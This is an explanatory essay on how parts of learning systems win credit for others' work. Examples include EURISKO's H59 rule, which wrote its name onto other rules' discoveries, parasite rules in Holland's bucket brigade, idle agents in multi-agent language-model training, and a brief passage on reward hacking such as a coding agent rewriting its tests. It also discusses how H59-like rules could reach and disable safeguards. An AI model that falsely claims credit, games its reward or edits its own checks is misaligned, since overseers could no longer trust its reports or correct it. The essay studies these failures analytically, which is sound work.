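# Credit assignment hijacking: how a component of a learning system can win reward for others' successes

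## What does it mean to win credit without contributing?

Credit assignment in machine learning is the process of determining which pieces of a system to strengthen after a success and which to weaken after a failure. Feedback usually arrives for the system as a whole. For example, a chess program receives one result after making forty moves, and a team of language models receives one mark for its final answer after exchanging a dozen messages. Some rule has to turn that single result into many separate adjustments, and it can strengthen a piece that contributed nothing to the result.

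In the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of learning agents, describes the problem in four parts: a task, a strategy for the task, feedback on how well things are going, and an adjustment, in which the learner uses the feedback to change the strategy. The strategy is made of interacting pieces and could be a set of rules, a group of people or a neural network. The feedback could be money, a reward signal or a loss (a number that measures a model's errors). The description is deliberately broad and covers voters who judge a government by its record and companies that hand out bonuses, since both have to work out who was responsible for what.

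A component is any piece of the system that can be adjusted separately, such as a rule, part of a network, an agent in a team or a single step in a long run. Credit is whatever the component receives from the adjustment. In the rule-based learning systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, credit is a number attached to each rule, called its strength. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) treats strength as the indicator of the rule's overall usefulness. In a neural network, credit is a change to the weights. Contribution, by contrast, is how much worse the whole system would do without the component. A good credit assignment scheme gives more credit to components that contribute more.

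In current methods, credit often follows contribution only loosely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and begins with how crude the standard approach is. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives every token of an answer the same credit, which is that answer's score minus the group's average. An agent that browses the web or writes software may take a hundred turns before anyone scores the outcome. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the task fail, the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

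### Credit and contribution in numbers

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, give contribution a simple formula, the marginal contribution of component *i*:

Δᵢ = R(all) − R(without i)

R(all) is the reward of the complete team, and R(without i) is the reward with component *i* removed and the others unchanged. If the difference R(all) − R(without i) is positive, the component helped. Zero means it was redundant, and a negative value means the team would have done better without it.

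A hypothetical quiz program faces 100 questions and earns a point for each right answer. It has three components: a searcher that looks up facts, a calculator that does sums, and an announcer that prints a polite line before each answer. The program scores 90 points, and its designer splits them equally among the components.

| Component | Score without it | Marginal contribution | Credit from an equal split | Credit minus contribution |
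|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 35 | 55 | 30 | −25 |
| Calculator | 55 | 35 | 30 | −5 |
| Announcer | 90 | 0 | 30 | +30 |

The announcer's 30 points are taken from the other two components, mainly the one that contributes the most. A harmful announcer would get the same credit. If its polite line garbled a few answers, so that the program would score 93 without it, its marginal contribution would be −3 but its credit would still be 30.

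The contributions add up to the total in this example, but often they don't. If the program had a second, identical calculator, removing either one would not lower the score, because the other would take over. Each would then have a marginal contribution of zero, even though removing both would lower the score by 35 points. So a marginal contribution of zero shows only that the current team can do without a component, not that the component is useless. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact. Once they do, an agent's contribution depends on which others are present. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble,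 and would give each calculator 17.5 points. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three components and more than a million for twenty.

Removing a component can also be impossible. Li and colleagues study a pair of language models in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker can be removed for comparison because the Solver can still answer from the question alone, but removing the Solver leaves no answer to score. For such cases, Ben-Gal and Tong offer another comparison, which keeps the agent in place and compares its actual output with what it would produce on average. This comparison is also reasonable, but it measures something different and can give a different result.

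The harder problem is that results alone don't show who contributed. Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin. In one system, the reward is 1 whenever the first agent's coin lands heads; in another, the second agent's coin decides. Both systems give a reward half the time, so nobody could tell from the rewards which agent mattered. Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general result that contribution can't be determined from the reward distribution. A log of everyone's actions helps but isn't always enough. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden circumstance determines the action, so even the full text record doesn't show whether the action helped or hurt. Measuring contribution properly requires rerunning the system with a change, which is expensive with large models. Most schemes therefore rely on a proxy, such as a name in a log, a place in the sequence of events, or team membership.

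### Three routes to unearned credit

A component can show any of these signs without making the contribution that the sign stands for. It can then gain credit well above its contribution because of how the scheme assigns credit. "Credit assignment hijacking" is a descriptive label for this, not an established term. Researchers who study classifier systems, Holland's rule-based learners, call such components parasites, while those who study teams of agents call them free riders or lazy agents.

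The first route is for a component to add its name to the record of who did what. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, kept such a record. Each concept had a slot for its worth, up to 1000, and another for its creator. According to the journalist George Johnson, the creator slots all held Lenat's name at the start and gradually filled with the names of the program's own rules. One of these rules, H59, increased its worth by adding its name to the list of discoverers for things other rules had found. In the quiz program, an announcer with write access to the log could put its name beside every right answer and collect all 90 points.

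Such a forgery wins credit only if the learning rule uses the forged entry. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which tendencies training strengthens, gives the example of a model that raises the reward number in its log files. If training uses a separate copy of the reward, the edit wins the model no credit.

A component can also get credit without forging the record, if the scheme credits each success to whichever component was selected. Ben-Gal and Tong consider two agents that each propose an answer and a router, a mechanism that chooses which answer to deliver. The router picks the first agent's answer with probability 0.8, and only the agent whose answer is delivered receives the reward. Suppose both answers are right. The system scores 1 with or without the first agent, so that agent contributes nothing, yet it receives 0.8 on average. The second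 agent would have received that 0.8 if the first were absent. Training on this reward increases an agent's own expected reward from being selected, which can lower the system's score. This bias disappears if the router ignores what the agents write, because an agent then can't affect the choice by changing its output.

The second way to win credit without contributing is to attach to a useful component. In Holland's bucket brigade, each active rule passes credit to the rules that set it up, so early steps in a chain earn something from a later success. Demski recounts that parasites could accumulate credit under this scheme by activating useful procedures while adding nothing themselves. Suppose the searcher and the calculator in the quiz program each pass a fifth of what they earn to whatever ran just before them. If they earn 55 and 35 points, the announcer, which always runs just before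 them, collects 11 points from the searcher and 7 from the calculator. The scheme is reasonable because a component that ran at the same point and reworded confusing questions would deserve those points. But it assigns credit only by when a component runs, so it rewards the announcer too.

The third route is an equal share of a common reward, which an agent can receive without doing anything. Training programs usually give each agent the full team score instead of a fraction of it, but either way an idle agent receives as much as a busy one. In the pair of agents that Li and colleagues trained, a shared reward gives the Thinker what they call a "spurious positive update" even when it is redundant on a question. Its marginal contribution to that question is zero, so a reward based on marginal contribution would produce no update.

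How much the idle agent gains in the long run depends on how the learning system uses credit. If credit accumulates, as strength does, every unearned reward adds to the agent's total. Policy gradient training instead makes whatever the agent just did more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Suppose the announcer chooses between two polite lines, neither of which affects the answer. Over many questions the same rewards follow both lines, so the updates favouring each cancel out and the announcer's choices drift in no consistent direction. Ben-Gal and Tong prove the general version, that a shared reward moves every agent in the right direction on average and that its fault is noise. Their result considerably weakens the complaint about spurious updates. An equal share can protect an idle agent from correction for a while, but it does not by itself steadily reward idleness, so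 if agents grow lazier during training, there is probably another cause.

### No intention needed

A component can win credit this way without wanting anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains the principle using cognitive patterns, a term it uses for any computation inside an AI that influences what the AI does. Its example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces leads training to select it, whether that behaviour was useful or just well placed. If a random change in the program put an announcer in front of the searcher, the announcer would keep its position for the same reason that a good searcher does.

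Biologists have studied the same logic for about a century. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these elements as stretches of DNA that promote their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when they are useless or harmful to the organism. One example is B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that an organism doesn't need to live or reproduce. An estimated 15% of species with complex cells carry them, and in one grasshopper species they are associated with lower egg production. In 1945, the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote of B chromosomes, "They need only be useful to themselves." *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes selfish elements as widespread across the tree of life.

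Biology also suggests that hijacking depends on a component being able to escape the fate of its host. Selfish elements spread mainly in species that reproduce sexually and outbreed, because this lets them move into new lineages. In a lineage that reproduces without sex, an element shares the fate of its host, and hosts without it tend to outcompete those that carry it. Something similar holds for learning systems. One branch of classifier system research, the "Pittsburgh style", gave up credit for individual rules and evolved whole sets of rules that survive or fail together. A rule in such a set cannot gain credit at the expense of the others, though a useless rule can still survive if the rest of its set does well. According to Demski, this approach gave up Holland's original aim of a system that learns as it goes. The parallel with genes shows that selection can favour a useless part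 without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in a trained model.

### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking, the better-known failure, happens to the system as a whole. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as training that raises a measurable stand-in for the goal while degrading the goal itself, for example when a coding agent rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, in which the measured objective improves through some gap or quirk in the measurement and the intended outcome does not improve. Under both definitions, the system learns the behavior because it raises the measured total.

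Hijacking need not change the measured total. The quiz program really earns its 90 points, and the grader scores it correctly, but the points are wrongly divided among the components. The total can even fall if credit determines how often each component runs, because an announcer with a lot of credit takes turns away from the searcher, and the program answers fewer questions. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play two agents, one that plans and one that carries out the reasoning. By the end of training, the reasoning agent contributed little, and the pair's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems had gone from 75.0 to 74.4. That difference is three problems, which is weak evidence of harm but better evidence that training can leave one agent idle without raising the score.

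The two failures can occur together, and then the removal test misleads. Suppose the quiz program's grader has a flaw and accepts any answer that comes with the words "source checked", and the announcer begins to print them. The score rises to 100 while the number of right answers stays at 90. Removing the announcer lowers the score by 10 points, so its marginal contribution is 10, even though it added no right answers. The formula compares rewards, so a flaw in the reward can distort the result.

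## What did EURISKO's self-crediting rule do?

EURISKO was Lenat's second attempt at a program that makes discoveries. The first, AM, started from set theory in the 1970s and rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. But Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported that AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after its first 200 discoveries. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next. He had written them for sets, and AM had moved on to numbers. In 1976 he was already working on a remedy, a program that could treat heuristics like any other concept, and so could test them, alter them and create new ones.

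Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored what it knew. Every concept had a unit, a record divided into named slots. Prime numbers, laser weapons and the heuristics themselves all had units. A heuristic's slots held its conditions and actions as short pieces of code in Lisp, the language the whole program was written in. A unit's Worth slot held its score out of 1000, and its MyCreator slot held the name of its creator.

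Some units needed two scores. The energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller, had one score for its value on a ship. That score fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour could stop the gun. The other score measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies with other weapons and gained little from them. A heuristic exists to help the research, so its Worth is in effect a score of the second kind.

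### How a rule's Worth changed

Lenat wrote that the research score reflected how compact the unit was, how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies EURISKO had built with it, and how many changes to it had proved fruitful, but he gave no formula. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he also read through the results and adjusted the system by hand, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. The H59 episode depends on a step that gives a rule Worth for being listed as a discoverer. The paper does not describe this step, and Lenat's account of the episode only implies that it existed.

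The log of a run on 20 March 1981, which Lenat left among his files (Lenat, 1981, *Starting EURISKO*), shows more of how EURISKO assigned credit. The program worked through an agenda of tasks, each with a priority and a CreditTo entry that named the heuristics behind it. The second task, a search for examples of perfect squares, had a priority of 825 and credited heuristic H7. Some tasks credited two heuristics, one that had proposed the work and one that had chosen which slot to alter.

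A rule's Worth helped set these priorities. Heuristic H1 proposed variations on rules that had produced a few good results and many bad ones. It set each proposal's priority to the average of its own Worth and that of the rule to be varied, so a higher Worth meant its proposals were tried sooner. Heuristic H2 looked up which rules had credit for newly created units, and deleted those whose creations had led to nothing and whose Worth was 175 or less.

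The rule's action code contained the name of the rule to credit for its proposals. When EURISKO copied H1 and altered the copies, most of them, such as H1-3 and H1-4, credited their proposals to themselves. But H1-2, which EURISKO made by altering the slot containing the name, still credited its parent, H1. Later in the run, EURISKO produced another variant of H1 whose code credited H1-2. Nobody designed these errors; EURISKO often chose at random which slot to change, and changing one word was enough to redirect credit.

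### The rise of H59

Lenat wrote that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with high worth, the heuristic H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesized, and its Worth quickly reached 999. This caused some excitement, but nobody could see what the rule was doing so well until close monitoring revealed it.

Another heuristic produced a conjecture, and EURISKO gave it a high score, perhaps rightly. H59 then added its own name to the list of discoverers. The evaluation mechanism read the list and raised the Worth of every discoverer on it, including H59. Without H59, the program would have made the same conjectures, given them the same scores, and used slightly less computing time. H59 therefore received almost the highest credit the system could give for a contribution that was zero or slightly negative.

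H59 put its name only on successful conjectures, which gave it an advantage over every rule that was credited for its own successes and failures alike. The real formula is unknown, but suppose each credit moves a rule's Worth a tenth of the way towards the conjecture's score. A rule credited for all its own conjectures, half scoring 900 and half 300, will hover around 600. A rule that starts at 500 and adds its name only to conjectures that score 900 reaches about 850 after twenty credits and keeps climbing towards 900. If the evaluator instead adds points for every success, the second rule's Worth rises to the ceiling, which fits the reported 999 better. Under either formula, the rule also avoids the blame that H2 assigns, because its name never appears on a failure.

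A high Worth probably also got H59 more chances to run. When other considerations were equal, EURISKO preferred heuristics with higher Worth, and the LessWrong wiki's entry on EURISKO concludes that the false credit would make EURISKO use the rule more often. Each extra run gave H59 another chance to claim credit for something. Lenat did not report whether this crowded out useful rules, so the damage to EURISKO's output is unknown.

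### Safeguards within the rules' reach

Lenat found this type of trick particularly difficult to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and so "would have access to any safeguards we might try to implement". A heuristic could have altered, disabled or deleted an ordinary check that stopped rules from adding their own names.

This openness was deliberate. Greiner (1981) explained in *Overview of EURISKO* that the program's own components had the same form as facts about mathematics or circuit design, and that the same editing functions worked on both. Users still made almost all the significant changes then, but the builders expected EURISKO to take over more of them. An earlier project text, *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), gives the example of a heuristic that destroys any unit that requires too many running statistics. A safeguard that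 tracked which rule had really made each conjecture would need many running statistics, so a heuristic like this could destroy it even though the heuristic has nothing to do with credit.

Heuristics did act on one another. Lenat described a second bug, a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It was machine-made itself, and EURISKO happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate. A safeguard could have disappeared just as accidentally. Any self-crediting rule would then have gained Worth again, and the system would have favoured the state without the safeguard.

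Lenat's eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He did not describe what he put in it. Protecting only the calculation of Worth would not stop H59, which would still get its 999 if any rule could edit the list used in that calculation. The protected code would also have to keep the list, by recording which rule was running when a conjecture appeared. Demski has since argued more generally for a protected evaluator. The question of who keeps the record also arises with language models that name their own useful steps.

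This protection went against the design, since Lenat had made EURISKO's control code editable so that the program could improve it. But he lost little, because by his own account EURISKO's changes to its control code had always resulted in bugs.

### A single witness

The original account of H59 is one paragraph in a 38-page paper. Lenat did not print the rule's code or a log of its rise, and he did not count how often it added its name to a conjecture or how many similar rules appeared. His remark about a "generic type" of trick suggests that there were others. He also did not say when H59 appeared. The run of March 1981 used only about a dozen numbered heuristics and their variants, and Lenat added H61 to H63 for Traveller, apparently that June. If he numbered the heuristics in order, H59 dates from between those months.

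Johnson retold the story after talking to Lenat, and some details differ. In Johnson's version, the rule searched the existing pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's version, it acted whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, adding its name to the list of discoverers. In both versions the rule took credit for discoveries made by others, but Johnson's account doesn't independently confirm Lenat's because Johnson relied on him.

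How much EURISKO achieved overall is also in doubt. Lenat entered its fleets in the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. He credited about 60% of the first win to himself and 40% to the program, and added that neither could have won alone. If the win needed both, each one's marginal contribution was the whole win, so the 60/40 split must rest on something else, such as Lenat's own sense of who did the work. The log from March confirms that he intervened closely. After task 118, he stopped the run and repaired a faulty function before letting it continue.

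Lenat described EURISKO's winning ideas as loopholes in the rules of the game. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left enough people to run the ship. Lenat also acknowledged that the program found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

Outsiders could check very little of this. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame writes that there were "grand claims but few eyewitnesses", that the papers avoided technical detail, and that Lenat kept the source code to himself. The blog post *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* says, more mildly, that Lenat's informal description of AM led later critics to misunderstand it.

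These doubts bear more on EURISKO's successes than on H59. A program can be much less inventive than its author believed and still produce a rule that adds its name to other rules' work. That requires only a list of names that rules can edit, a score that depends on the list, and random changes to code. The March log is direct evidence of the random changes, and it shows that credited names were part of the rules' editable code. Lenat also had little reason to invent a story in which his program's evaluation failed. The episode is credible as an anecdote, but it can't show how often such rules arise or how much harm they do.

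### The recovered program

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis on AM and found them in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory, along with much of EURISKO. Earlier searches had missed the files because a password protected them during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, then published *EURISKO*, a version that runs in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of Lenat's dialect of Lisp. White_Flame reports that the code needed almost no changes.

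The discovery shows that EURISKO existed as a working program, but it has not confirmed the story of H59. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports finding the rule, and nobody appears to have published a run in which it or a similar rule emerged. Failure to reproduce the rule would be only weak evidence against the story, because EURISKO made many of its changes at random, Lenat steered the runs by hand, and he did not record which version of the program produced H59.

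A more practical test would be to write H59 by hand, add it to the recovered program and watch its Worth. If its Worth climbed towards 1000, the evaluation mechanism rewarded falsely claiming credit, at least in that version. If it did not, someone would have to check whether the recovered code already included the protected layer. Neither result would show that EURISKO came up with the rule by itself.

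## How can a rule live off others in the bucket brigade?

Holland's bucket brigade pays each rule according to what runs directly after it, and has no list of discoverers to which a rule like H59 could add its name. But a rule that runs at the right moment and posts the right message can still collect payments that other rules earned.

### Rules that compete for a turn

A classifier system is a learning program built from many small IF–THEN rules. Holland, who called these rules classifiers, proposed the idea in 1976 and presented the first working version with Judith Reitman in 1978. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* describes the standard design that followed. The rules communicate through a shared list of messages, each a string of 0s and 1s. Some messages describe the environment, such as a sensor reading, and the rules post the others. A rule's condition is a string of the symbols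 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit, so the condition 1#1 matches 101 and 111.

At each step, the program compares every rule with the messages on the list. The matching rules compete, and the winners post new messages or operate a device such as a motor. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, picks strong rules as parents, recombines and mutates them, and replaces weak rules with the offspring. The goal is a group of rules that solve the task together, rather than one best rule.

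The design could work in practice. In 1983, David Goldberg trained a system of only 60 rules, with room for five messages, to run a simulated gas pipeline. It received hourly readings of pressure and flow, and had to set the inflow and detect leaks. After about 1000 simulated days, it controlled the pipeline effectively.

### What a rule pays and what it earns

To pass credit back to the rules that set up a success, Holland turned the competition into an auction. Each matching rule makes a bid:

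bid = c × specificity × strength

The constant c is well below 1, for example 1/8. Specificity is the number of positions in the condition that are not #, so 1#1 has a specificity of 2. Holland included specificity because he assumed that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant.

The highest bidders run, and each winner's strength falls by the amount of its bid. The winner's suppliers, the rules whose messages satisfied its condition, split the bid equally. On the next step, the winner becomes a supplier and receives a share of the bid from any rule that uses its message. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active on that step share it equally, in addition to any bids they receive.

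Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if sales cover purchases. The system needs no memory of long sequences, because each rule exchanges payments only with the rules active just before and after it. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, proved that the payments nevertheless reach the start of a chain. Once strengths stop changing, each rule's bid equals the bid it receives, so every rule in the chain has the same strength.

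Reaching that point takes time. Suppose three rules run in sequence, all starting with almost no strength, and the last one receives a payoff of 100. If each rule bids a tenth of its strength, the last rule passes about 10 to the middle rule on the second run, and the middle rule passes about 1 to the first rule on the third. Holland acknowledged that a rule n steps before the payoff has to wait about n repetitions.

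### The parasite that goes broke

Holland's paper includes a parasite. It involves a rule with two conditions, one that checks the environment and one that checks for a message from another rule. For example, a robot might have these three rules:

- The walker drives through a door if the sensors show an open door and another rule has posted "door ready". Behind the door is a charger worth 100.
- The opener opens the door and posts "door ready".
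- The echo posts "door ready" but leaves the door alone.

The echo is the parasite. When it runs without the opener, the door stays shut and the walker's first condition fails, so the echo pays its own bid but no rule pays it for its message. Holland argued that such losses would eventually leave it too weak to compete. If the echo bids a tenth of its strength each time, ten unpaid runs reduce that strength from 500 to 174.

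This argument holds only if the echo fails nearly every time. Suppose someone else has left the door open on one run in five. On those runs, the walker drives through and pays its full bid of 100 to the echo, so the echo earns 20 per run on average. The echo's strength settles at 200, where its bid is also 20. Whether that is too little to compete depends on how much the other rules bid.

Holland also mentioned "a more interesting case", in which the parasite and the useful rule are active at the same time, but said it was beyond the scope of his illustration. This case matters because, in the robot example, if the opener and the echo run together, the door does open, the walker runs, and its bid goes to both rules that posted the message.

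### When both rules run together

Holland's formulas are enough to work out what happens next, given some assumptions:

- Every rule bids a tenth of its strength.
- The walker is the only rule active when the payoff of 100 arrives.
- The echo runs whenever the opener does.
- The highest bidder controls the motors. The echo moves nothing, so it takes a separate place on the message list.
- Strengths change only through bids and payoffs.

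A rule's strength stops changing when its bid, which is a tenth of its strength, equals its income, so its strength settles at ten times its income. (Grefenstette's version multiplies the reward by the bid fraction, so strength settles at the reward itself, but the logic is the same.) Without the echo, the walker earns 100 per run, so its strength settles at 1000 and it bids 100. The opener receives that bid, so its strength also settles at 1000 and it also bids 100.

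When the echo joins in, the walker still earns 100 and bids 100, but it now splits its bid between two suppliers, giving each 50. The opener's strength falls towards 500 and its bid towards 50, although it does the same work as before. The echo's strength also settles at 500.

Now suppose a rival rule turns the robot towards a weaker charger, worth 60. The rule's strength has already reached 600 in other rooms, so it bids 60. That would have lost to the opener's original bid of 100, but it beats the opener's reduced bid of 50. The robot takes the weaker charger and earns 60 instead of 100.

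| Situation | Opener's strength | Opener's bid | Rival's bid | Robot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No echo | 1000 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Echo takes half the walker's bid | 500 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Echo gone, highest bid always wins | 500 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Echo gone, opener has had three more runs | 635.5 | 63.6 | 60 | 100 |

If the rival is present from the start, it takes over before the opener's strength reaches 500. This happens after the opener has received 16 shared payments, when its strength is about 593.

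Holland's argument applies once the rival has taken over. The echo can still post its message, but the door stays shut, so the walker never pays it. The echo loses its strength, as Holland predicted, and is below 50 after 22 such runs. But the opener doesn't recover, because a rule's strength changes only when it runs and the rival always outbids the opener. The loss of 40 per run therefore continues even after the echo has lost its strength.

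This depends on the highest bid always winning, as in Holland's 1985 description. Smith (2008) notes in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* that most traditional systems instead chose the winner by chance, with odds in proportion to the bids. The opener, bidding 50 against the rival's 60, would still get 45% of the turns. After the echo disappeared, each of the opener's runs would earn it the full 100. Its strength would rise from 500 to 550, 595 and 635.5, overtaking the rival after three runs. While the echo was present, the robot would earn about 78 per run on average, compared with 85 without it. Some random exploration therefore makes the harm smaller and temporary.

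A tax on inactive rules would have the opposite effect. Some later systems took a little strength from matching rules that lost the competition, to favour stronger rules. Under such a tax, the opener would lose strength every turn the rival won.

The echo does no harm if the only rival is worth less than 50. The opener still wins with half its former strength and the robot still earns 100, although the credit for opening the door is wrongly divided. Weaker rivals become a threat only when there are more parasites. With three echoes, for example, the walker passes 25 to each supplier, so a rival worth 30 can take over.

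The echo can be harmless to earlier rules in the chain or halve their strength, depending on what triggers it. Suppose a fourth rule brings the robot to the door and posts "at door". If this message triggers both the opener and the echo, the fourth rule receives 50 from each and loses nothing. If a sensor reading triggers the echo instead, the echo's 50 leaves the chain, and the fourth rule's income falls from 100 to 50.

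A parasite can become stronger than its host if its condition is less specific. Suppose the echo's condition has half as many specified positions as the opener's, so that the echo bids a twentieth of its strength instead of a tenth. With an income of 50, its strength then settles at 1000, twice the opener's. The two rules make equal bids, but the genetic algorithm chooses parents by strength, so it would favour the echo.

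### A share of the payoff for an idle rule

An idle rule can also live off others without relying on a useful rule's message. All the rules active at the payoff receive equal shares, so a rule that switches on a lamp just as the robot reaches the charger receives 50 of the 100. It, too, settles at a strength of 500, where it loses as much in bids as it receives.

Here the damage starts at the end of the chain. The walker now earns 50, settles at 500 and bids 50. The opener receives only that 50, so it also drops to 500, even without an echo. If the lamp rule responds to a sensor rather than a message from the chain, every earlier rule also loses half its strength. An echo would halve the opener's income again and reduce its strength to 250.

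A lamp rule that is active at every charger would change very little, because it would also halve the rival's bid from 60 to 30, and the opener's bid of 50 would still win. The robot goes wrong only if the lamp comes on at the better charger and not at the other one, because the opener then bids 50 against the rival's 60. An idle rule therefore does most harm when it is active at only some successes.

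Bidding does limit idle rules that run all the time. A lamp rule that is active on all five steps of a task pays five bids but receives only one share of 50. It earns an average of 10 per step, so its strength settles at around 100, while a lamp rule that runs only at the payoff step keeps its strength of 500.

Holland had a good reason to reward every active rule. He described a general "going home" rule that stays active throughout a journey, whatever route the system takes. It receives a share of the payoff on arrival, and on the next journey it passes part of this to the rule that started the plan. The first rule in a long sequence can then gain credit on the second run, rather than after one repetition for each step. But the "going home" rule, like the lamp rule, can be active without acting on the environment, and the payoff formula treats the two alike. Denying reward to rules that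 don't act on the environment would stop the lamp rule from free riding, but it would also remove Holland's remedy for long chains.

Bucket brigade systems distributed credit in different ways, so any claim about how vulnerable they were has to specify the method. In Bull's account of Holland's system, the environment's reward goes to the rule that produced the last output, so the lamp rule would get nothing. But each winning bid is shared equally among all the previous step's winners, so the echo could collect a share just by running alongside the opener, without posting "door ready".

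### Credit from someone else's success

The early mathematical analyses could not have revealed the echo, because they allowed only one rule to run at a time. Grefenstette simplified the model this way and expected its main insights to hold for the full system. But his proof of equal strengths does not apply when two suppliers share a payment, because the walker then has a strength of 1000 and its suppliers have 500 each.

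A rule can live off others even when only one rule acts at each step. Thomas Westerdale showed how in *The Bucket Brigade Is Not Genetic* (in Grefenstette, ed., *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, 1985). In his example, rules run in groups of three, and the only possible sequences are hbc, dbe and dfg. Rule e earns a payoff of 10, and the others earn nothing from the environment.

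Suppose the system completes 40 runs of hbc, 40 of dbe and 10 of dfg. Rule b earns 10 when e follows it and nothing when c follows it, so it averages 5. It passes about 5 to whichever rule came before it. Rule h always comes before b, so it receives 5 per run. Rule d receives 5 on 40 of its 50 runs and nothing on the other 10, when f follows, so it averages 4. The bucket brigade therefore favours h over d, even though runs that start with h earn nothing and runs that start with d earn 8 on average.

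Rule h lives off d even though the two never run together. Both have b as a customer, and b's strength combines its successes after d with its failures after h. Westerdale explained that the scheme rewards a rule when the next rule is usually successful, whether or not it succeeds this time. He called a scheme "safe" if its adjustments never lower the expected payoff on average, and his example shows that his version of the bucket brigade is not safe.

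The example is a strong theoretical objection, though not an experiment. Westerdale studied a version without bidding because Holland's auction was much harder to analyse, and he wondered whether leaving it out had made the scheme look worse than it was. He also saw a benefit in rewarding a rule for reaching a useful intermediate state, since this reduces the effect of luck. For example, the opener still deserves credit for opening the door if the walker then trips.

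Grefenstette notes that a related method, the temporal-difference methods Richard Sutton analysed in 1988, would distinguish the two situations because it attaches predictions to states of the environment rather than to rules. The state after h and b could have a value of zero, and the state after d and b a value of 10. But most tasks have too many states to store a value for each, so Grefenstette counts the bucket brigade's use of rules as an apparent advantage.

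### Did parasites prove hard to eliminate?

Demski writes in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that the parasite problem "proved difficult to solve" and that the difficulty of credit assignment split the field. The formulas support the claim that the bucket brigade was vulnerable to parasites, but there is less evidence for the historical claims, because researchers at the time mostly wrote about other problems.

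Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, warned that the bucket brigade might not adequately reinforce long sequences of actions. The same year, Rick Riolo published two papers on its performance, one on long sequences and the other on default hierarchies, in which more specific rules take over from a general rule where it would make mistakes. Two decades later, Smith named the same two problems as the most notable weaknesses of classifier systems and referred readers to a 1989 review by Stewart Wilson and Goldberg. Bull cites that review for the broader complaint that Holland's full system was complex and rarely performed as hoped. Bull mentions Riolo and George Robertson's 1988 work only as an early application, to predicting sequences. Neither Smith nor Bull lists parasites among the main failures.

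This is evidence against a well-known parasite crisis, but only weak evidence that parasites were rare. In the robot example, an echo without a strong rival takes half the opener's income but leaves the score at 100, so an experimenter who tracked performance would have missed it. Parasites could also have contributed to the trouble with long chains. If each step of a chain has one parasite that draws its bids out of the chain, the strength of the useful rules halves at each step back, from 1000 to 500, 250 and 125. An early rule with a strength of 125 looks much the same whether parasites have taken its income or payments have not yet had time to reach it. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to remove the suspected parasites and run the system again.

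*Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) gives the most direct experimental evidence that misplaced credit does harm, though in a different system. Cliff and Ross rebuilt ZCS, a simplified classifier system that Wilson introduced the year before. A simulated animal moves around a grid, sees the eight surrounding cells, and receives a reward of 1000 when it reaches food. In a simple grid, a population of 400 rules quickly learned to take nearly the shortest path. But as Cliff and Ross increased the number of moves needed to reach the reward, the system became less stable and sometimes failed suddenly and unpredictably.

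They blamed the system's tendency to create new rules too quickly and its over-general rules, which had so many # symbols that they matched situations in which their actions were wrong. An over-general rule can build up strength next to the food, where moving left happens to be correct, and then win turns in distant cells where moving left leads away from the food. Like Westerdale's h, it gains influence in one situation from credit earned in another.

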